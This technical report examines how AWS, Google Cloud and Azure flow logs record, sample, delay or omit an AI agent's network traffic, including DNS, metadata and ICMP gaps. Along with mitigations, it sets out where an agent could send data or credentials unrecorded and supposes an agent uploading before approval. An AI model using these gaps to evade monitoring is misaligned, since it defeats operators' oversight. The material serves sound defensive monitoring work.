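An operator can measure the delay by having a machine contact a known address and timing how long the record takes to appear. A few tests at different times of day would be more informative than the published averages, but they wouldn't establish an upper limit.

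### Three requests over one connection

Opening an encrypted connection takes several exchanges before any useful data can flow, so a program that expects to contact the same server again often keeps the connection open. All requests over that connection have the same five-tuple, including the source port.

Suppose an agent makes three requests to the same server over one connection:

| Time | Request | Data sent | Data received |
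|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:10 | Fetch a list of files | 1 kilobyte | 5 kilobytes |
| 14:00:30 | Check whether an upload has approval | 1 kilobyte | 5 kilobytes |
| 14:00:50 | Upload a file | 200 kilobytes | 1 kilobyte |

Each request takes less than a second, and the connection closes at 14:00:51. The providers would write roughly these records, counting only the machine's own interface:

| Provider and setting | Records | Contents |
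|---|---|---|
| AWS, 1 or 10 minutes | 2, or 4 if an interval ends partway through | Total for each direction and interval |
| Google, 5 seconds | 6, if sampling misses none of the requests | Three bursts in each direction |
| Google, 1 minute or longer | 2, or 4 if an interval ends partway through | Total for each direction and interval |
| Azure | 2 tuples | A begin tuple without counts and an end tuple with all the data |

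On AWS, the outgoing record's byte count would typically be a little over 202 kilobytes and the incoming record's a little over 11. (Nitro intervals can be shorter than a minute, so there could be more records.) Azure's end tuple would contain both totals. An investigator can't divide these totals into requests, because a single upload with a longer reply would produce the same numbers.

The records also omit the order of the requests. If the agent had uploaded the file first and checked for approval afterwards, the AWS and Azure records could be identical. Someone who wants to know whether the agent waited for permission would need the server's log or the agent's own.

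Google's default five-second interval is a partial exception. The large outgoing burst would be in the last of three intervals, so the records preserve the order of the bursts and probably the time of the upload. They don't show the number of requests, because several small requests within five seconds go into one record for each direction, while a slow request that crosses the end of an interval is split between two. With intervals of a minute or longer, the information about order and timing is mostly lost.

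A count of flow records is a poor measure of how active an agent was, because it depends as much on how the program manages its connections as on what the agent did. If the program had opened a new connection from a new source port for each request, AWS would have written at least six records and Azure six tuples for the same work.

Traffic analytics merges even these separate connections. It ignores the source port, so connections from the same machine to the same address and port go into one entry if the direction, protocol and firewall rule also match. In Microsoft's example, two machines communicate 100 times in an hour, and the 100 raw entries become one. The merged entry keeps the number of flows and the total data, but not the time of each exchange.

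For the older log format, Microsoft defines FlowEndTime in these entries as the time when the last of the merged flows started. By that definition, a single connection that opened at 14:00 and lasted half an hour would have 14:00 as both its start and end time. The raw files in storage are a better source for questions about a single action.

### Matching a record to a tool call

A tool call is one action that the agent requests through its harness, which normally logs the time. Matching the agent's log to the flow log by time often leaves several possible calls for a record instead of one.

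An AWS record with a start time of 14:00:10 and an end time of 14:00:51 could cover traffic at any time from 13:59:10 to 14:00:51. The window begins 60 seconds before the recorded start time because that time may be up to 60 seconds late. It ends at the recorded end time, which may be late but not early. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds would make about 20 calls in this 101-second window, and any of them could have caused some of the traffic.

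The agent's log also has timing problems. A command can start a program that keeps running in the background after the harness logs the command as finished, so the program's traffic may coincide with a later, unrelated call. The harness's clock may also disagree with the provider's. If the harness takes its times from the guest, software with administrator rights there can change that clock, but this would not affect the provider's timestamps.

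The destination and the amount of data can narrow the choice. If only one of the 20 calls involved the server in the record, that call is the most likely cause. If the agent's log lists the two small fetches but omits the upload, 202 kilobytes of outgoing data would be far more than the fetches would send, which gives the investigator good reason to look for a missing request. If the agent's log omits one of the fetches instead, the difference is only about a kilobyte, too little to notice among headers and resent packets.

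Recording the source port makes matching much easier. If the harness, or a monitoring program on the machine, logs the full five-tuple of each connection together with the tool call that opened it, an investigator can look up the same five-tuple in the flow log. The investigator then needs timestamps only to distinguish connections that reused the same port. This still doesn't separate requests that share a connection, unless the operator also makes the software open a new connection for each call. That would slow the agent down somewhat, but may be worthwhile for a few sensitive actions such as uploads.

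### Review, alerts and prevention

These delays don't hinder a review the next day, but they matter in the first hour after an incident, when a missing record may be late or may never arrive. An investigator who searches the log that early should note the time and repeat the search later.

Flow logs can also trigger alerts, but these come minutes after the traffic. On AWS, an alert based on CloudWatch Logs would typically come about six minutes after a transfer starts, even with one-minute intervals. At 100 megabits per second, a machine can send 4.5 gigabytes in that time. The 200-kilobyte upload in the example would have finished in under a second. An alert can still help someone stop a transfer that lasts for hours, or suspend the agent before it does the same thing again.

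On Azure, the delay depends partly on the type of alert. An alert for a forbidden address needs only the begin tuple, so it can arrive up to five minutes earlier than an alert for a large amount of data. With traffic analytics' default settings, either could take about two hours.

Flow log records arrive too late to stop a short upload, whatever the settings, because the provider writes them after the packets have passed. Stopping the upload requires a control that acts on the traffic itself, such as a firewall rule that blocks every destination outside the permitted list.

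## How many connections does sampling miss?

On Google Cloud, many short connections never get a flow record because Google examines only a sample of the packets. Large transfers almost always leave a record, so the log works well for measuring traffic but much less well for finding one brief exchange between an agent and an unfamiliar address.

### Primary and secondary sampling

Google samples twice. In the first stage, primary sampling, it picks packets on the physical host and combines them into log entries. According to Google Cloud, the sampling rate varies with the load on the host, and customers can't set it. No field in the record gives the rate. *Understanding Byte and Packet Counts*, a paper by Ephi Sachs and Danny Raz that Google Cloud published in December 2025, gives the example that a quiet host might sample every packet, while a host with massive traffic might sample one in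 1,000.

The load can come from other customers' machines on the same host, so the chance of recording an agent's connection depends partly on their activity. The agent's own traffic also adds to the load. If the agent downloads a very large dataset, the sampling rate may fall for everything else its machine sends at the time, whether or not the agent intends this.

In the second stage, secondary sampling, Google discards some of the finished entries at a rate the customer sets. According to Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Flow Logs*, the default depends on how the customer turned logging on. Google keeps 100% of entries by default if the customer used the Network Management API, which Google recommends, but only 50% if they used the Compute Engine API or turned logging on while creating a subnet in Google's web console. A customer can therefore lose half the entries without choosing to.

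The Compute Engine API accepts a rate of zero, which leaves logging on but keeps no entries. An investigator should therefore check the secondary sampling rate before reading the log. An operator who adds a second configuration at 100% without removing an old one at 50% gets every entry but also duplicates, because each configuration writes its own set.

The effective sampling rate is the primary rate multiplied by the secondary rate. With a primary rate of 10% and a secondary rate of 50%, it is 5%. Google estimates the original number of packets by dividing the number sampled by the effective rate, so five packets sampled at 5% are logged as 100.

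### Google's accuracy figures

Sachs and Raz publish this table of how accurate the packet counts are, in percent:

| Packets reported in the logs | Median host | 90th percentile host | 99th percentile host | 99.9th percentile host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93 | 81 | 66 | 46 |
| 100,000 | 97 | 94 | 89 | 83 |
| 1 million | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| 10 million | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| 100 million | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
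| 1 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Hosts at higher percentiles have lower sampling rates, usually because they carry more traffic. The counts for nine in ten hosts are at least as accurate as those for the host at the 90th percentile. An accuracy of 81% means the reported count should be within about 19% of the true count, with 95% confidence.

The figures date from April 2025 and apply when the customer keeps all log entries, which is a secondary sampling rate of 100%. For a lower secondary rate, the reader first multiplies the reported packet count by that rate, so a log that reports 200,000 packets at 50% belongs in the row for 100,000. Google does not offer the table as a service guarantee.

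Accuracy depends on the number of packets that Google actually sampled, which the paper calls c:

```
packet count error ≈ 196% / √c
```

The number 196 comes from the 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean that cover 95% of a normal distribution. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many sampled packets. Copying the PDF as text drops the square root sign, and without it the formula doesn't match the table.

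The error in the byte count also depends on how much packet sizes vary. The formula measures this by the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the packet sizes divided by their mean:

```
byte count error ≈ 196% × √((CV² + 1) / c)
```

If all packets are the same size, CV is zero and the two errors are equal. The table assumes sizes vary little. This is often wrong for the outgoing side of a download, where a machine mostly sends acknowledgements with no payload. If nine in ten outgoing packets are empty and the tenth is full, CV is 3 and the byte error is about 3.2 times the packet error. A small upload mixed in with these acknowledgements would be especially hard to measure.

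### The chance that a connection leaves a record

The paper gives the accuracy of the counts, but not the chance that a connection leaves any record. That chance can be estimated from the table.

The first step is to recover the primary sampling rate. On the 90th percentile host, a count of 10,000 packets has an error of 19%. The error formula gives 19% when c is about 106, so the host sampled roughly 106 packets in 10,000, or 1.06%. The same calculation gives about 0.33% for the 99th percentile host and 0.13% for the 99.9th, which is close to the one in 1,000 in Google's illustration. Because of rounding, the rate for the median column could be anywhere from about 4% to 9%.

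If the primary rate is p, Google misses any one packet with probability 1 − p. If it picks each packet independently, it misses all n packets of a connection with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the connection leaves at least one entry is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Independence is an assumption, but Google Cloud does state that connections with more packets are more likely to be sampled, which is consistent with the formula. The results below also assume that the customer keeps all entries, and they count packets in both directions because Google samples both.

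| Packets in the connection | Median host (p of 4–9%) | 90th percentile host (1.06%) | 99th percentile host (0.33%) | 99.9th percentile host (0.13%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18–38% | 5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 56–85% | 19% | 6% | 3% |
| 100 | 98% or more | 66% | 28% | 12% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 96% | 73% |

Connections as short as those in the first two rows are common. Microsoft's published sample Azure log has five outbound connections to port 443, with 3, 5, 7, 7 and 55 packets. If the same five connections had left a 90th percentile host on Google Cloud, the log would have a 44% chance of missing all five. The chance would be 77% on a 99th percentile host and 90% on a 99.9th percentile host.

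The 200-kilobyte upload from the earlier example needs about 140 full packets. It would leave a record about 78% of the time on the 90th percentile host, 37% on the 99th and 17% on the 99.9th. To have a 95% chance of leaving a record, an upload would need to be about 0.4 megabytes on the first host, 1.3 on the second and 3.3 on the third. A password or an encryption key fits into a single packet, so sending one is much less likely to leave a record.

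Splitting an upload into many small connections doesn't help an agent get through primary sampling without leaving any record, because the chance of leaving one depends on the total number of packets. For the same reason, repeated contact is easier to find than a single visit. Ten connections of 20 packets each leave at least one record 88% of the time on the 90th percentile host and 49% on the 99th. Opening each connection also adds packets, which raises the chance slightly.

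When two of the customer's own machines communicate, either host can record the connection, provided both machines have logging turned on and the hosts sample independently. With two 90th percentile hosts, the chance of recording a 20-packet connection rises from 19% to 35%. When an agent contacts an outside address, only the agent's host can record the connection.

The table behind these estimates uses average sampling rates, but the rate on a real host varies. This makes the chance of recording a connection slightly lower than estimated, because that chance falls more when the host is busy than it rises when the host is quiet. A host that samples 2% of packets half the time and almost none the other half averages 1%. It would record a 20-packet connection about 17% of the time, compared with 18% for a host that always samples 1%.

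An operator usually doesn't know which column applies to the agent's machine, but one way to find out is to send 1,000 single-packet UDP messages to a known address, each from a different source port, and count the records. If all entries are kept, about 11 records would suggest a sampling rate near 1%, and three would suggest 0.3%. Counts this small give only a rough estimate, and the rate may be different an hour later.

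### How keeping half the entries affects large transfers

If a connection produces a single entry, keeping 50% of entries halves its chance of appearing in the log. For the 20-packet connection, that chance falls to about 10%, 3% and 1% on the three busier hosts.

Secondary sampling can also remove traffic that primary sampling would almost never miss, because Google discards a share of the finished entries rather than the packets. Suppose an agent uploads 50 megabytes within one five-second aggregation interval. Google writes one entry for the upload and one for the acknowledgements coming back. If it discards each entry independently with 50% probability, both disappear a quarter of the time.

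A steady one-minute upload produces about 12 outgoing entries at the same setting, and the chance of losing all 12 is one in 4,096. With a one-minute interval, the upload may fit into a single outgoing entry. A longer interval and a lower secondary rate both save money, but together they make losing a large transfer much more likely. An operator who wants to check on an agent should set the secondary rate to 100%, which removes this problem but doesn't affect primary sampling.

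### Small connections that look large

When a small connection does leave a record, its counts are usually too high. Google Cloud describes the packet and byte fields as estimates based on sampled packets. If Google samples packets at rate p, it has to count each sampled packet as 1/p packets to make up for the ones it missed. At the rates above, one sampled packet counts as about 94 packets on the 90th percentile host, 300 on the 99th and 760 on the 99.9th. With 50% of entries kept, these numbers double.

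The byte count is scaled up in the same way. On the 99.9th percentile host, one full packet with 1,448 bytes of payload appears as about 1.1 megabytes. If the 200-kilobyte upload leaves a record there, Google has most likely sampled only one of its packets. If that packet was full, the record shows more than five times the real amount of data. If it was the packet that opened the connection, which normally has no payload, the record shows hundreds of packets and no bytes.

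A single packet could therefore trigger an alarm set at one megabyte. An investigator who finds such a record should first check whether the same log contains many small records with the same packet count. If it does, each probably represents one sampled packet, and the record is evidence that the machine exchanged something with the address, but very weak evidence of how much.

Estimates for large transfers are better, but still too imprecise to compare closely with a file size. The 390-megabyte file from the earlier example needs about 270,000 full packets. The error in that count would be about 4% on the 90th percentile host and 10% on the 99.9th.

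### Accurate totals and missing connections

Errors in single records largely cancel out when a reader adds up many records. Suppose a company's machines, all on 99th percentile hosts, make a million connections of 20 packets each. Google would sample about 66,000 of the 20 million packets, and its estimate of the total packet count would be within about 1% of the true number. But about 936,000 of the million connections would leave no record. The estimate is still close because each recorded connection counts for hundreds of packets, which makes up for the missing connections.

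Sachs and Raz therefore recommend looking at longer periods, combining connections and applying as few filters as possible. They consider about 100,000 packets enough to identify the main sources of traffic, and millions enough to divide up costs.

Sampled logs can answer some questions about agents, such as whether their machines sent far more data this week than last. But most questions about an agent's conduct concern one machine, one address and perhaps a few minutes, and every filter that narrows the search leaves fewer sampled packets. A single connection to a forbidden server may contain only 20 packets, and sampling can miss all of them even when the weekly total is accurate.

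### Studies of sampled traffic

Network researchers studied this problem well before cloud flow logs existed, because routers also sample packets to save memory and processing time. In *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (2006), Mai, Chuah and colleagues ran detection programs on full traffic data from a large Internet provider's backbone and on samples of it, then compared the results.

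One recording covered about 17 hours in April 2003. In the full data, the researchers' program found 21 sudden changes in the number of new flows, which can signal an attack. When they sampled one packet in 10, it found 19 of them. At one in 100 it found six, and at one in 1,000 only one.

The researchers also looked for port scans, in which a machine tries many addresses or ports to find ones that respond. One detection method found 79.6% of the scanning machines in the full data, but only 45.6% when the researchers sampled one packet in 500. When they sampled one in 10, it found about 81%, but false alarms tripled. False alarms rose because the method treated a lone SYN packet as a failed connection attempt, and sampling had reduced many ordinary connections to a single SYN.

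In the recording used for port scans, sampling one packet in 100 left only 6.91% of the flows. The formula above gives that share if every flow has about seven packets. Real flows vary widely in size, but the result suggests that the 19% estimate for a 20-packet connection on a host with a similar rate is not too pessimistic, and many connections have fewer than 20 packets.

Mai and colleagues also tried selecting whole flows at random, regardless of size. When they kept about 8% of flows, the program found 18 of the 21 sudden changes, compared with six when packet sampling left the same share of flows. Google's secondary sampling works more like random flow selection, since it doesn't favour large flows, while its primary sampling works like packet sampling.

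*Characterizing and Improving Distributed Intrusion Detection Systems* reports a similar loss for Snort, a program that searches network traffic for signs of known attacks. Detection dropped considerably even when Snort received a sample of one packet in five. The comparison is loose because Snort can examine the content of packets, which flow logs don't contain.

These experiments used old traffic, and their detection programs were designed for complete data. Newer programs might work better on samples, but no program can recover a connection's address if the sample contains none of its packets.

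### Do AWS and Azure sample?

AWS's *Flow log limitations* does not list sampling, although AWS may still skip some records. Microsoft says Azure's virtual network flow logs "record all IP flows going through a virtual network", and its description of how logging works does not mention sampling.

The published examples are consistent with AWS and Azure counting every packet. If a provider sampled one packet in 100 and scaled up, every packet count would be a multiple of 100. Azure's example log has counts of 1, 2, 3, 4, 22 and 33, and AWS's examples include counts of 4, 20 and 1,219. These few examples don't prove that the providers count every packet on a busy machine. Still, a 20-packet connection should normally leave a record on AWS or Azure, but normally won't on a busy Google host.

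Microsoft does sample traffic on ExpressRoute, its private lines between Azure and a customer's premises, using a separate product. According to Microsoft's *Azure ExpressRoute Traffic Collector*, the product samples at a fixed rate of one packet in 4,096 and might not collect short flows. By the same formula, it would record a 20-packet connection about 0.5% of the time. If an agent on Azure briefly contacts a server on the company's premises over such a line, the connection will probably appear in the virtual network flow log but not in the Traffic Collector's records. This mismatch would be no reason to suspect tampering with either log.

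## Which traffic is never logged, and where else is it recorded?

Sampling misses connections by chance, so traffic that goes on long enough will eventually leave a record. But providers exclude some traffic from the flow log whatever its volume. On AWS, for example, the flow log omits DNS lookups sent to Amazon's own resolver, even if a machine makes a million of them.

Most excluded traffic is routine communication between a machine and its provider and has little bearing on an agent's conduct. Name lookups and requests to the instance metadata service matter much more, because lookups can reach outside servers and programs can obtain credentials from the metadata service.

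### AWS's ten exclusions

AWS lists ten kinds of traffic that its flow logs don't capture:

| Excluded traffic | Purpose | Importance for judging an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups at Amazon's DNS resolver | Turning names into addresses | High |
| Instance metadata (169.254.169.254) | Reading the machine's settings and temporary credentials | High |
| Endpoint to Network Load Balancer | Middle stretch of a private connection to a service | Some |
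| Short-lived regional NAT gateways | Sharing an outward address for a few minutes | Some |
| Mirrored source traffic | Copying packets to a monitoring machine | Low, if AWS means only the copies |
| Amazon's time service (169.254.169.123) | Setting the clock | Low |
| DHCP | Getting an address and network settings | Low |
| ARP | Finding the hardware address that belongs to an IP address on the local network | Low |
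| Windows activation | Confirming the Windows licence with Amazon | Low |
| The default router's reserved address | Contacting the router itself | Low |

Some of these exclusions are narrower than they look. AWS omits DNS lookups only when they go to its own resolver, and logs all traffic to a DNS server that the customer runs. The time exclusion covers a single address, so AWS still logs requests to time servers on the Internet. The router exclusion covers only packets addressed to the router itself, so AWS still logs traffic that passes through the router on its way out of a subnet, such as a packet sent to a website.

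AWS does not log traffic between an endpoint and a Network Load Balancer. An endpoint is a private address in the customer's VPC that leads to a service elsewhere, and a Network Load Balancer spreads incoming connections over several machines. If an agent uses an endpoint to reach a service behind such a load balancer, the log of the agent's machine still shows the connection to the endpoint, but an investigator has to check the endpoint's configuration to find out which service the agent reached.

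If someone deletes a regional NAT gateway within minutes of creating it, the gateway may have no flow records. The record for the machine that sent the traffic still gives the destination, but it is harder to match to the public address in a website's log. The API audit log, which lists requests to create, change and delete cloud resources, should show when the gateway existed and whose credentials created it.

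AWS's wording on mirrored traffic is ambiguous. It most likely means that the source machine's flow log omits the mirrored copies but still records the original packets. AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* is no clearer, stating only that flow logs do not capture mirrored traffic. If mirroring also removed the machine's ordinary flow records, operators who use both features would have a serious problem. An operator can check by turning mirroring on, making a known connection and looking for its flow record.

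AWS also records less detail about traffic that VPC Block Public Access stops. This setting cuts a VPC off from the Internet, so an operator might well use it to isolate an agent. The flow log can show the blocked attempts, but without their byte counts, even if the customer asked for them. AWS also leaves out the entries that normally mark skipped records, so the customer can't tell from this log whether any attempts are missing.

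### What do Google Cloud and Microsoft document?

Neither Google Cloud's nor Microsoft's overview of flow logs has a comparable list. Google Cloud's instead lists the protocols it samples: TCP, UDP, ICMP, ESP, GRE and RDMA. ESP and GRE carry traffic through tunnels between networks, and RDMA moves data directly between the memories of two machines, mostly for large computing jobs. Google samples only outbound flows for RoCE, one form of RDMA. Protocols not on the list, such as SCTP (a less common alternative to TCP), presumably leave no record.

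The list doesn't show whether Google Cloud logs DNS lookups and metadata requests. A virtual machine on Google Cloud reaches both the metadata service and its default DNS resolver at 169.254.169.254. These requests use TCP or UDP, which Google samples, but Google does not state whether it samples them at this address. The physical host might answer them before they reach the point of capture. AWS's exclusions can't be used to infer Google's, because Google built its capture system separately.

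An operator can test whether Google excludes metadata requests by making a thousand of them and searching the log for 169.254.169.254. At five packets per request, and with all log entries kept, even the 99.9th percentile host from the sampling estimates would have about a 99.8% chance of recording at least one. An empty result would strongly suggest that Google excludes them. Lookups need a separate test because Google might treat them differently, even though they go to the same address.

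Microsoft's claim to record "all IP flows" conflicts with its FAQ for the Chinese edition of Azure, where it states that neither virtual network flow logs nor the older NSG logs support ICMP, the protocol ping uses. ICMP runs over IP, and its messages can carry data. If the same limit applies to Azure elsewhere, a machine can use ICMP to exchange data with an outside address and leave no flow record. An operator whose agent doesn't need ping can prevent this by blocking outbound ICMP.

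The FAQ also says that NSG flow logs don't support ESP or AH, two protocols for protecting traffic between networks. It doesn't say whether virtual network flow logs support them.

Azure machines reach the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, and Azure's DNS resolver and other platform services at 168.63.129.16. The second address looks like an ordinary Internet address, so an investigator could mistake it for an outside party. Microsoft's overview does not mention whether flow logs include traffic to either address. The only direct evidence about lookups is the customer comment described earlier, which said that lookups through Azure DNS never appear in the logs.

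Some Azure customers may already have the data to check whether flow logs omit traffic to 169.254.169.254 and 168.63.129.16. Network Watcher, the Azure service that includes flow logs, has an optional extension that runs inside the virtual machine. Microsoft says the extension contacts the first address on port 80 and the second on port 8037. If a machine with the extension has plenty of flow records but none for these two addresses, Azure probably excludes them.

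| Traffic | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups at the provider's resolver | Excluded | Not documented | Not documented, but a customer reports that they are missing |
| Instance metadata | Excluded | Not documented | Not documented |
| DHCP | Excluded | Not documented | Not documented |
| Ping (ICMP) | Included | Included, subject to sampling | Excluded, according to the FAQ |

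### Services and subnets without flow logs

Agents often do part of their work away from their own machine. For example, a harness might run each piece of code in a short-lived container or call a function that the provider runs on demand. Some of these services don't support flow logs, even if the customer has turned on logging for the whole virtual network.

*Virtual Network Flow Logs not saving to Storage Account* (Crofton, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes an automated workflow that called a key store, file storage and an AI model over an Azure virtual network. Crofton turned on flow logs, got no error message and checked the usual causes of failure, but no logs appeared. A Microsoft moderator replied that Azure can capture flow logs only at virtual machines and at scale sets, which are groups of similar virtual machines.

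The moderator also listed services that did not support flow logs in February 2025. These included Azure Container Instances, Azure Functions and Logic Apps, which could all run an agent's code or tools, as well as App Service, Azure DNS Private Resolver and three database services.

This list may be partly out of date. The moderator took it from the documentation of the older NSG logs and said it applied to the new ones too. It includes NSGs attached to the second version of Application Gateway, a load balancer for web traffic, but Microsoft now lists Application Gateway as supported by virtual network flow logs. Microsoft still confirms that apps under an App Service plan are unsupported. An operator should therefore test each service the agent uses, and shouldn't treat the absence of an error message as proof that logging works.

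Similarly, Google Cloud samples traffic from Cloud Run, its service for running containers without managing a machine, only if the customer has set up Direct VPC egress. This feature sends the container's outbound traffic through the customer's own VPC. AWS Lambda functions run by default in a network that AWS owns, so the customer's flow logs don't cover their traffic either.

An operator can record such a service's outbound traffic by routing it through a firewall that keeps its own log, if the service allows this. Microsoft, for example, offers a log of the flows that pass through Azure Firewall. The log misses any traffic that bypasses the firewall, so the operator also has to make sure that the service has no other outbound route.

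Other gaps affect a point in the middle or at the far end of a connection, and matter less if the operator logs the agent's own machine:

| Gap | What the machine's own record shows |
|---|---|
| Azure can't log traffic at a private endpoint (a private address for an Azure service) | The machine's address and the endpoint's address |
| Azure doesn't log outbound traffic from virtual machines to an ExpressRoute line at the gateway's subnet | The flow from the machine towards the company's premises |
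| Google doesn't log proxy-only subnets, which hold the proxies behind some of its load balancers | The load balancer's address, but not the machine behind it |

Logging an ExpressRoute gateway's subnet doesn't capture all the traffic passing through it, though customers may assume it does. Microsoft warns that these logs omit outbound flows from virtual machines, and that traffic using a faster route called FastPath bypasses the gateway altogether. It tells customers to log at the virtual machine's subnet or network interface instead.

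For load-balanced traffic, Google Cloud can add the name of the load balancer's forwarding rule to the machine's record. This helps an investigator find out which group of machines handles the traffic, but it doesn't identify the machine that answered.

Azure's older logs have further gaps. Microsoft's *Flow logging for network security groups* says that these logs exclude certain sizes of virtual machine and can fail on machines with heavy network traffic. Microsoft recommends moving both kinds of machine to the newer logs. Packet and byte counts can also be missing for inbound TCP connections that match the customer's own firewall rules, unless the customer sets a flow timeout for the network.

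Some traffic between containers never reaches a capture point because it stays inside one machine. Customers of Google's container service can make this traffic visible with a setting called intranode visibility.

### Name lookups and resolver query logs

When a program looks up a name, the provider's resolver checks whether it has a recent answer stored. If not, it normally has to query other name servers, including the one the domain's owner chose. A lookup is therefore a channel from the machine to the outside, even if the machine never connects to the address it receives.

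Suppose an operator blocks all outbound connections from an agent's machine but leaves the provider's DNS resolver available. On AWS, the flow log might show no outbound traffic even though the resolver passes some of the machine's lookups to servers outside the cloud. To establish that the machine sent nothing out, the operator also needs a record of the lookups or a rule that restricts them.

AWS has offered resolver query logging since August 2020, when it announced the feature in *Amazon Route 53 Resolver Now Supports VPC DNS Query Logging* (2020). Customers turn it on for each VPC, separately from flow logs. It covers DNS lookups that the resolver answers itself, sends over the public Internet or forwards to the customer's own DNS servers.

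According to AWS's *Resolver query logging* (2025), each entry can include:

- the name the machine asked for, the type of record it wanted and the time
- the machine's address and ID, and the ID of its VPC
- the resolver's answer, including any address it returned
- the action of any DNS firewall rule that applied

A DNS query log contains the names missing from flow records, which can help an investigator work out why a machine contacted an address. But it doesn't identify the program that made the lookup, so lookups by a background updater and an agent on the same machine look alike.

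The log also omits repeated lookups that the resolver answers from its cache. In AWS's example, a machine looks up accounting.example.com, and the resolver logs and caches the answer. If the machine looks up the same name before that answer expires, the resolver answers from its cache and doesn't log the second lookup.

This gap is less serious when the question is whether anything left the cloud. The resolver answers a cached lookup without contacting an outside server, so the unlogged lookup carried nothing out. AWS logs the lookups that the resolver has to pass on.

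Caching is a bigger problem when reconstructing what an agent did. If an agent looks up a server at 14:00 and again at 14:04, and the cached answer lasts five minutes, only the first lookup appears in the query log. An investigator examining a connection at 14:04 has to search at least five minutes back to find the name.

AWS's example involves only one machine. If the resolver also reuses cached answers across machines in the VPC, the agent's lookup may be missing from the log while an earlier entry for the same name lists a different machine. A missing entry for the agent's machine is therefore weak evidence that the agent never looked up a common domain name, such as a popular website's.

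AWS's query log also omits lookups that a machine sends to a resolver other than AWS's. The flow log does record a lookup sent to an outside resolver, but only as a connection to that resolver, without the name being looked up. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter, recommends that customers who need the query log for compliance block outbound traffic on port 53, the usual port for DNS, over both TCP and UDP. That rule doesn't stop lookups that some programs send inside encrypted web traffic, and the flow records for those lookups look like visits to a website.

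CloudWatch Logs limits how fast it accepts entries, so AWS advises customers with high lookup rates to send query logs to S3 to avoid throttling. This is worth doing for an agent's machine even if its normal rate is low, because an investigator would want a full record of any unusual burst of lookups.

The query log may also contain machine IDs that don't appear in the customer's account. AWS says these can come from the customer's own use of Lambda, CloudShell (a command line in the browser) or AWS container services, so an unfamiliar ID isn't by itself a sign of an intruder. It may also reveal lookups by a function whose connections never reach the customer's flow log.

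The domain's owner may hold another record of the lookup. AWS's *Public DNS query logging* describes a log for customers who use AWS to answer lookups for their own domains. It contains the name looked up, the time and the AWS location that responded. If the owner shares it, this log can confirm that a lookup reached the domain's name server, but it also omits lookups that a resolver answered from its cache.

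On Azure, one option is to send DNS lookups through Azure Firewall, which can log all the lookups it handles as a DNS proxy. The log won't include lookups that a machine sends directly to Azure's resolver. Google's Cloud DNS service can log queries, but the customer has to turn logging on.

A query log records lookups but doesn't prevent them. To keep an agent from sending information out through DNS lookups, an operator on AWS can use DNS firewall rules that allow a short list of domains and block the rest. The query log then records which rules applied and any attempts to look up a blocked name.

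### Metadata requests and API audit logs

A program often needs to use the cloud provider's own services, for example to read a file from storage. Instead of keeping a permanent password on the machine, the customer can give the machine an identity with certain permissions (AWS calls this a role). The program then obtains and uses credentials in three steps:

1. It asks the metadata service at 169.254.169.254 for temporary credentials.
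2. It receives credentials that carry the permissions of the machine's identity.
3. It sends requests to the provider's API, the interface through which programs control cloud services, and uses the credentials to prove that it has permission.

On AWS, the flow log omits the first two steps. If the program contacts the API from the same machine, the log records the third step, but only as a connection. When a virtual machine contacts Cloud Storage, Google Cloud adds the service's name to the flow records but not the request, so an agent that lists files and an agent that deletes one could leave very similar records.

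A program can also send the credentials to another computer and use them from there. The agent's machine then has no flow record of the API requests. Its flow log may include the transfer of the credentials, but that transfer is small enough to go unnoticed among other traffic, and on Google Cloud sampling may well miss it.

The API audit log is therefore the place to look for later use of the credentials. This log is CloudTrail on AWS, Cloud Audit Logs on Google Cloud, and the Activity Log plus separate service logs on Azure. A typical entry gives the identity that made the request, the action, the time and often the source address. If the credentials of an agent's machine appear with an unfamiliar address, someone may have used them elsewhere, and only the audit log, among these records, can show what they did.

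However, API audit logs don't record everything by default. CloudTrail normally logs the creation of a storage bucket (a container for files), but the customer has to turn on logging for reads and writes of the files inside it. Google leaves most of its data access logs off by default, and Azure's Activity Log covers changes to cloud resources but not reads of stored data. An agent could therefore download a thousand customer files from the operator's storage without the audit log recording any of the downloads. The flow log would show a large transfer from the storage service, but not the file names.

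An audit log also shows which credentials were used, but not which program used them. If an agent and a backup tool share a machine's identity, their requests can look the same. Giving the agent's machine its own identity, with as few permissions as possible, makes the entries easier to interpret and limits what the agent can do with the credentials.

The operator's API audit log also misses requests the agent makes with someone else's credentials. If the agent uploads a file to a stranger's S3 bucket with keys the stranger supplied, the operator's flow log would show a transfer to S3, but any audit entry would be in the stranger's account. API audit logs don't cover requests to services outside the cloud provider, such as a public code-sharing site.

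Evidence that a program asked for credentials would mean little anyway, because ordinary software for using cloud services does so automatically, often without the programmer's knowledge. The important facts are what the credentials allow and what someone did with them. If the agent doesn't need cloud services, the safest choice is to give its machine no identity. On AWS, the customer can also turn off the metadata service for that machine.

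### Packet mirroring

Packet mirroring copies whole packets to another machine, but it doesn't cover every kind of traffic that flow logs leave out. AWS excludes ARP, DHCP, instance metadata, NTP (the protocol for setting clocks) and Windows activation traffic from both mirroring and flow logs.

Traffic mirroring appears to exclude more NTP traffic than flow logs do. The only NTP traffic AWS omits from flow logs is traffic to its own time service, but it excludes NTP from mirroring without naming an address. A machine that contacts an outside time server should therefore leave a flow record, but its NTP packets should be missing from the mirrored copy.

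Mirroring might capture lookups at Amazon's resolver, because AWS doesn't include them in its list of traffic it can't mirror. These would include repeated lookups that the resolver answers from its cache, which the query log omits. AWS doesn't confirm that mirroring captures any of these lookups, so an operator should test it before relying on it.

Google's exclusion is broader. Google Cloud's *Use Packet Mirroring* states that, for security reasons, Packet Mirroring doesn't copy packets sent to any address in 169.254.0.0/16, which includes the metadata service's address. Google's default resolver uses that same address, so mirroring should also miss DNS lookups sent to it.

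Google's mirroring also can't copy traffic to services that other customers publish through Private Service Connect, Google's system for private connections to services. Flow logs do record this traffic from the agent's machine, subject to sampling, so an operator who replaced them with mirroring would lose some coverage.

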